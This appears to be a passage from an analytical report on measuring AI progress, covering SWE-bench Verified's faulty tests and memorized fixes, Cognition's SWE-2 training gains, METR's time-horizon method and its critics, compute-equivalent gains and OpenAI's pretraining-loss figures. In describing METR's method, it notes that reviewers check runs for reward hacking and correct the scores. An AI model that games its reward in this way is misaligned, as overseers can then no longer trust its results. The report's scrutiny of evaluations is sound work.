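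Slow checking also means fewer trials, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky result for a real gain. Selective reporting can make a gain look larger than it is. Anthropic published every outcome, but it could truthfully have advertised a 65% success rate by reporting only Claude's three best targets. A company that announces one successful experiment may have run others that failed. A binding rate means little unless the failures are reported too, whereas a correct mathematical proof is still correct however many attempts failed before it.

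The AIntibody contest is a good model for a fair trial. According to a press release from Aureka (2026), which won one of the contest's three challenges, 29 organizations took part. Teams had 14 days to submit their designs and could enter at most 10 antibodies each in that challenge. The organizers then made and tested the entries under identical conditions. The deadline and entry limit stop a team from submitting hundreds of designs and publicizing only the best.

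A trial also needs comparison groups to measure what a model adds. Comparing experts who have the model with experts who don't, all with the same specialized tools and budget, would show how much it helps people who already know the field. Trials with novices don't measure this. The organizers should fix the targets, the filter and the definition of success beforehand, include some targets with no published binders, and record every human intervention.

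To show that reasoning post-training caused a gain, the trial would also need to test the same model as it was before that stage, with the same tools and computing budget. Neither protein study made this comparison. OpenAI sent only GPT-6.2's designs to the laboratory, and Anthropic compared two finished models.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If one method's true success rate is 11% and another's is 19%, researchers need about 310 designs from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Spreading the designs over many targets matters as much as the total number, because success depends heavily on the target. 72 of Claude's 90 designs bound the easiest target, and none bound the hardest.

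## Measuring the gain in coding and in the length of tasks

Code is much quicker to check than laboratory work, so there are far more measurements of progress in coding than in biology. Most are benchmark scores, but since 2025 researchers have also measured the length of the tasks a model can handle, which lets them put very weak and very strong models on one scale.

### How a repository benchmark works

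SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python repositories, each holding a software project's code and its history. Each problem started as an issue, such as a user's report of a bug, that a programmer had since resolved. The model has to repair the code as it was before the issue was resolved, without seeing the tests that check the repair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores each repair with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

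The tests usually come from the programmer who fixed the original issue, and they sometimes check for that particular fix. In one problem, the programmer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import the function by name, but the issue never mentions it, so a model that fixes the bug some other way will fail. In another, the programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the issue given to the model describes only one.

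OpenAI tried to remove such problems in August 2024 by releasing a subset, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Most developers reported their scores on these 500 for the next year and a half.

### How SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful

DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2025. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was tests that required details the issue didn't specify, as in the `get_annotation` case.

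About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are therefore faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly earn.

Some models solved faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the issue. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it had apparently learned from public material about the project.

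OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. A new model can therefore gain several points because its pretraining data included more of the answers, and a reader could easily mistake this for the effect of reinforcement learning.

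OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its researchers found leaks in SWE-bench Pro too, but they were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems. It also made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so even its own scores from before and after that date are hard to compare.

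A repair can also pass fair tests and still be poor code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, rejected half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, mainly over code quality and the project's conventions. At that rate, a model whose repairs pass the tests 80% of the time would have about 40% of its repairs accepted. Reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests does not directly close this gap, because a tidy repair and a messy one earn the same reward.

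### One model before and after more training

Most comparisons between coding models mix the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of changing the base model. In September 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a rare comparison that keeps the base model the same. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an existing model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The table uses the scores in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), with two models from other companies for comparison.

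| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 | 55.8% | 57.9% |

These are the developer's own figures, and Cognition also created FrontierCode. That benchmark has 100 tasks, so the gain on it amounts to about six more tasks solved, which could be partly luck. Similar gains on the other three benchmarks make it less likely that luck explains the whole improvement.

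K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding agents, so the 4.5 to 5.8 points measure only what another round added. The total effect of reinforcement learning on this model must be larger. Even so, this comparison is much more informative than comparing SWE-2 with Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, which scored 37.7% on DeepSWE, 35 points lower. SWE-1.7 started from a different model about a third the size of K3, and K3 already scored 31 points higher than SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it.

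Equal gains in points can also represent different reductions in failures. SWE-2 eliminated 38% of K3's failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 7% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 still solved less than half as many tasks as Fable 5.1, although the two models' FrontierCode scores were almost equal.

Cognition was also training for something that these scores leave out. The reward for each rollout was

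$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λ_e sets how heavily cost counts at each level of reasoning effort. Suppose λ_e is 0.05 per dollar. A success that costs $2 earns 0.90 and one that costs $8 earns 0.60. A model trained this way could keep exactly the same score and still be a better product, because it would reach that score more cheaply.

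### How METR measures a time horizon

None of these percentages tells an employer what size of job a model can do. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, proposed a measure that does in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it:

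1. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest many hours.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
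3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores where they find it.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic one. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the human time for a task and β is the slope, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

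Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 4-hour task is one doubling below that horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 65%. For a 2-hour task, it is 77%. At the 80% horizon, β times the number of doublings below 8 hours equals ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, which puts the 80% horizon at 1.6 hours.

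A model with an "8-hour horizon" is 80% reliable only on tasks of about an hour and a half. For 99% reliability, the same curve gives a task length of under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The gap can be wider in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That implies a slope of about 0.4. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the two horizons aren't separate measurements. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall if the model gets better at very long tasks. Successes on those tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if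 the model does them as well as before.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

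### What the horizons show

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several models, and the table also includes METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours |
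| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on a larger set of tasks and 109 days on the old set. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

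The newest estimates are the least certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 few of METR's tasks were too hard for the best models. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that the data on METR's page was unchanged five months later.

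A few tasks can therefore have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the frontier models of the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which developers train on for other reasons. One or two extra successes would have raised a model's horizon noticeably without showing much about its ability at other kinds of work.

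The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to o1's 40-minute one falls within this easier range. The improvement was real, but the tenfold increase exaggerates how much the first reasoning model added.

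The human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any particular horizon, unless METR's testers were systematically stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

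This growth can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. METR chooses and adjusts the harness in which it tests each model, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that much of the recent advance probably came from harnesses and other tools around the model. He also objects that 50% is a low bar for reliability. On METR's benchmark, 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons, but that doesn't make a model with a low 80% horizon any safer to leave unattended.

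### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of the differences: a program scores every task, the agent never has to work with anyone else, and few tasks limit its resources or penalise mistakes. Witkin also criticises the small, unrepresentative group of people who provided the human times, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. That conclusion goes too far, since a model that can do debugging that would take a person 12 hours is plainly more capable than one that can only do 4 minutes' worth. But METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result and not just whether it passed automatic tests.

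Evaluations can include messier work by measuring progress on a real project instead of marking tasks pass or fail. In July 2026, METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the cheaper choice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. A 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an already highly optimised record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

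In November, METR also updated its main measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

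We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning mostly improves work that a program can check. But it could also arise because people find it easier to notice faults in an evaluation design than in a program that passes its tests.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeeded on their own at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

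Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), one for technical questions and one for training environments.

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
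| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The low score for serving code is surprising, because coding is where developers have done the most reinforcement learning. Task length may explain some of the difference, since watching a training run could often take less time than rewriting the software that runs a model. Serving code also has to be fast and work with a large existing system, while a typical benchmark repair only has to pass its tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

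These rates don't come from a fixed test. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, so the rates would understate the progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks suit the agents, which would have the opposite effect. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), had further limits. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI points out that the report's charts left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart shows a 50% success rate, although the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

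### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that time-horizon charts are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and that agents at Google do so on tasks of about 9 minutes. Naam then estimates benchmark horizons for current models by extending METR's results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times the real-task figure for OpenAI, and six hours, which is 41 times the figure for Google.

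Part of this gap comes from the extension. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own measurements is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But that model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using in October, so measuring the newer ones directly would probably give a larger gap.

METR's method accounts for much of the rest. Its testers start each task with little or no background, like a new contractor, and METR cautions against reading an 8-hour horizon as 8 hours of an experienced employee's work. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own experienced staff, 16 minutes of their work could be a task of up to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, and messier tasks could explain what remains. The largest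 error in ErnestScribbler's analysis is a factor of 2.3, which is too small to close the gap by itself.

Naam's second argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The answer here depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's formula can be fitted to OpenAI's two bands of tasks by treating them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale:

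| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original seven-month trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The slope fell from 0.69 to 0.46 because the success rate on the longer tasks rose by a larger factor. This is the flattening that METR warned about. A fit to two bands can't show whether agents failed to improve on 15-minute tasks, and both 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

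Naam is right that a benchmark horizon should not be read as the length of real job a model can do unsupervised. There is weaker evidence that real progress is much slower than benchmark progress, because the tasks changed along with the models. OpenAI could test whether it is slower by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers assigned in March and giving them to each new model, with the code restored to its state at the time.

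## Separating the causes of the gain

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in base model, reinforcement learning, thinking time and harness all at once. By late 2025, the usual explanation for recent progress was that most of it came from reasoning training and longer thinking, and little from larger models. That was probably right for 2024 and 2025, but it explains 2026 poorly, because base models began improving quickly again that year.

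### The experiment that outsiders can rarely run

The ideal experiment starts from one base model, keeps the problems and tools fixed, and changes one thing at a time. To separate training from thinking time, a researcher needs four scores. These are invented:

| | Up to 1,000 tokens | Up to 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 20% | 25% |
| After reasoning training | 30% | 70% |

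The total gain is 50 points. A researcher who adds the training first credits it with 10 points and longer thinking with 40. A researcher who adds longer thinking first credits it with 5 points and the training with 45. The splits differ because the model gains 35 of the 50 points only when it has both, and there is no correct way to divide those 35 points between the two.

Real models probably behave somewhat like this, since the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think for longer. Training also lengthens a model's answers, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain on AIME combines the effects of training and longer answers, even though the base model was held fixed.

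Outsiders can rarely fill in all four cells. They would need the base model, the finished model and control over how many tokens each one writes. The leading American developers seldom release their base models or even say which one a product started from. Guessing the wrong base model can skew the estimate, because a stronger starting model can account for most of a gain, as it did when Cognition moved from SWE-1.7 to SWE-2. The effect of tools has to be measured separately, by testing the same model with and without them.

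### Converting a gain into pretraining compute

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). To calculate it, they took the GPT models with known scores and estimated training compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then found the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided the compute at that point by what the non-reasoning model had actually used. With a simple curve of this kind, the calculation is

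$$S(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_{10} C - m)}}, \qquad \text{CEG} = \frac{C^*}{C_0}$$

where S is the score, C is pretraining compute, m is the value of log₁₀ C at which the score reaches 50%, and b is the steepness. C₀ is the compute of the non-reasoning model, and C* is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.

Suppose the ordinary model scores 50%, its reasoning counterpart scores 75%, and b is 1.15. A score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so log₁₀ of the CEG is ln 3/1.15, or 0.96, and the CEG is about 9. The same scores would give a CEG of 17 if b were 0.9, and 6 if b were 1.4. Researchers can estimate b from only a handful of models, so the uncertainty is large. The uncertainty grows near the top of a benchmark. Raising the reasoning model's score from 50% to 52% would increase the CEG by 17%, but raising it from 95% to 97% would nearly triple it.

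On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI estimated a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 9 for o1 over GPT-4o. It made the same kind of estimate on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME, using several OpenAI reasoning models, and then for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so developers got the benefit of a tenfold larger pretraining run for little extra training compute, although the longer answers took more compute to generate.

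A tenfold larger run is partly hypothetical because there may not be enough text for one, as Epoch AI notes for the largest values. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much bigger model, provides a rough check. It scored below o1 on Anthropic's capability index, so the gain from reasoning was evidently large, even if the exact multiple is uncertain. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an existing, smaller Claude model.

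The choice of model pairs is another weakness. Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, because Anthropic had called it only an "upgraded version". They also considered their comparison of o3 with GPT-4o speculative, since o3 might have been built on GPT-4.1. SemiAnalysis has since reported that o3 was built on GPT-4o.

The method may also underestimate the gain. Newer GPT models used better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve relates the whole improvement to compute alone. This makes the curve too steep, so it understates how much extra compute it would take to match the reasoning model's score.

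A CEG also applies to only one benchmark. With its longest thinking setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times higher on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models across its whole benchmarking hub, about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, while most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, or on a test of creative fiction.

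These tasks are hard to check or depend on vision, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers. The 10% figure probably makes the gains look more general than they are, because people who build benchmarks prefer questions with checkable answers.

### Training or thinking time

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking switched off, so they compared that version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate the effect of training, and compared 3.7 with and without extended thinking to estimate the effect of longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain. Compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) multiply, so if the total were 10, an even split would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

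Ord reached a different conclusion from the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Switching off extended thinking doesn't stop a model from reasoning in its visible answer. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off, and that turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

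Ord therefore plotted each score against the logarithm of the number of tokens the model wrote. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay slightly below it, and Ord took that gap as how much training raised the score for the same number of tokens. He attributed the rest of the gain, the rise along the line, to longer thinking.

| Benchmark | Gain from training, in points | Gain from longer thinking, in points | Share from longer thinking |
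|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The extra tokens account for most of the disagreement with Epoch AI. On MATH, longer thinking added 28 points over a roughly 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. Doubling or tripling the tokens should therefore add 6 to 9 points. If the version without extended thinking lies on Ord's line, it scores 12 to 15 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and under Epoch AI's method all of that counts as a gain from training. Those points make up 34% to 44% of the total gain, much closer to an even split than Ord's 18%. Ord is right to correct for the extra tokens, and his figures are the better estimate of what training added at a fixed length.

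A straight line can't continue past 100%, which matters most for the mock AIME, the source of the 92% figure. But Ord found that longer thinking still accounted for most of the gain with any reasonable S-shaped curve. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the true effect of reasoning training would be even smaller than he estimated.

But Ord's split corresponds to adding the training first in the four-cell table above. It doesn't show what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored if Anthropic had made it write 30 times as much without the training, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could have skipped the training and kept 82% of the gain. Ord says that training taught the model to use the longer chains productively. His percentages are most useful for working out costs, because they give the share of the improvement that a developer has to pay for again with every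 query.

They also describe just one pair of models, from early in Anthropic's work on reasoning. More reinforcement learning might raise the whole line, and the benefit could then appear as fewer tokens used instead of a higher score. If training lifts the MATH line by 10 points without changing its slope, the model can reach its old score with 70% fewer tokens. Ord would like to see how the line moves when a developer uses ten times as much reinforcement learning. Staff at the companies could easily run this comparison, but outsiders have only the released models, which also include every other improvement made in the meantime.

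### What the base models contributed

The log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 measure the base model directly, which neither calculation does. The test text is a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should use log-perplexity as a shared measure for agreeing on safety limits.

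The last column below converts each figure into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Thezvi reports that Microsoft measured its own model on the same text with OpenAI's permission.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model behind the mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

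The loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5, while their 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, rose from minutes to hours. If the measurements are right, most of that progress came from post-training, longer thinking and better harnesses, but they don't show how much each contributed.

Outside evidence supports the idea that growth in pretraining compute paused. Transformer reports that each GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and that continuing the trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for such a run, while also needing chips to serve customers and run experiments.

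The loss then fell steeply, starting with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automated research. The difference between a 2025 model and a late 2026 model therefore includes a large improvement in the base model and shouldn't be credited to reasoning training alone.

The mathematical breakthroughs that followed OpenAI's switch to a better base model are the clearest example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, so the task stayed roughly the same, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of two product launches. thezvi objects that everything tends to improve at once, so the timing doesn't prove that the base model's lower loss caused the jump. OpenAI could check by training an older base model with the same reinforcement learning, then testing it on the same problems with the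 same thinking time.

In Pachocki's theory, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. He says that GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Other evidence is consistent with his theory. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models, and in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with lower pretraining loss gained more from the same reinforcement learning.

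The theory is hard to refute, though, because any ability a model shows after reinforcement learning can be said to have been there all along. Log-perplexity can't settle this, so researchers have instead looked at what base models can do when given many attempts.

### Doubts about the loss measurements

Two details thezvi mentions could support Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact. OpenAI had little held-out text, and it changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

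A new tokenizer can hide real progress. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, and GPT-4's average loss on it is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 tokens, each one contains more text and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have an average loss of 1.01, so a model that still averaged 0.91 would be an improvement. Its total loss would be 819, which is 10% lower, but the graph would show no change. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Dividing the total loss by the file's size in bytes would avoid the problem, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested that developers may need to do so to compare models with different tokenizers.

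The size of a fall in loss is also hard to interpret, because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. The loss fell by 16%, from 0.91 to 0.76, but if the lowest possible loss on this text is 0.6, the avoidable part fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Code is also only one kind of text, and a base model could learn a lot of biology without getting better at predicting OpenAI's software.

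These doubts affect the flat stretch more than the later fall, because the tokenizer changed near the start of the flat stretch. Some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have come from pretraining after all. The tokenizer change can't explain o1's lead over GPT-4o, because the two models have about the same loss.

Shared measurements would make comparisons between companies more informative. Microsoft describes MAI-2 Base as in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and the two companies use the same tokenizer. If the finished models differ widely on a coding benchmark, most of the difference probably comes from what each company did after pretraining.

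### Whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

Researchers can also examine the timing of progress. If reasoning training mattered, capabilities should have improved faster once developers adopted it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for checking this because it can still measure progress after any single benchmark becomes too easy.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how it built a similar index for mathematics. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

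$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability gives 73%, and another gives 88%. The software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

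Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon from October 2024. In a different comparison, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The fitted trend bends in April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September. The fitting method may explain the mismatch. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, a continuous line with one bend will fit best when it bends before September.

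For the 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. Each time, it withheld the later data and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers hadn't focused on in training, but WeirdML also has only a year of data from before reasoning models.

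A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggests that METR's 80% horizons were nearly flat after GPT-4, rose quickly while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. If so, reasoning training gave a large boost but did not permanently speed up progress. Epoch AI's analysis better supports a lasting change, although several other accelerating curves also predicted well.

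The timing supports a change in 2024 but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers increased models' thinking time, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The three measures that accelerated all draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and this overlap could make them accelerate together.

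### A second acceleration, at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the estimated multiple was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

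METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began, thezvi reports.

If Claude helps a researcher find a better training method, the next model improves because of that method, so AI assistance isn't an alternative to better pretraining or reinforcement learning. METR's 80% therefore explains why Anthropic is finding improvements faster, but not which stage of training they affect.

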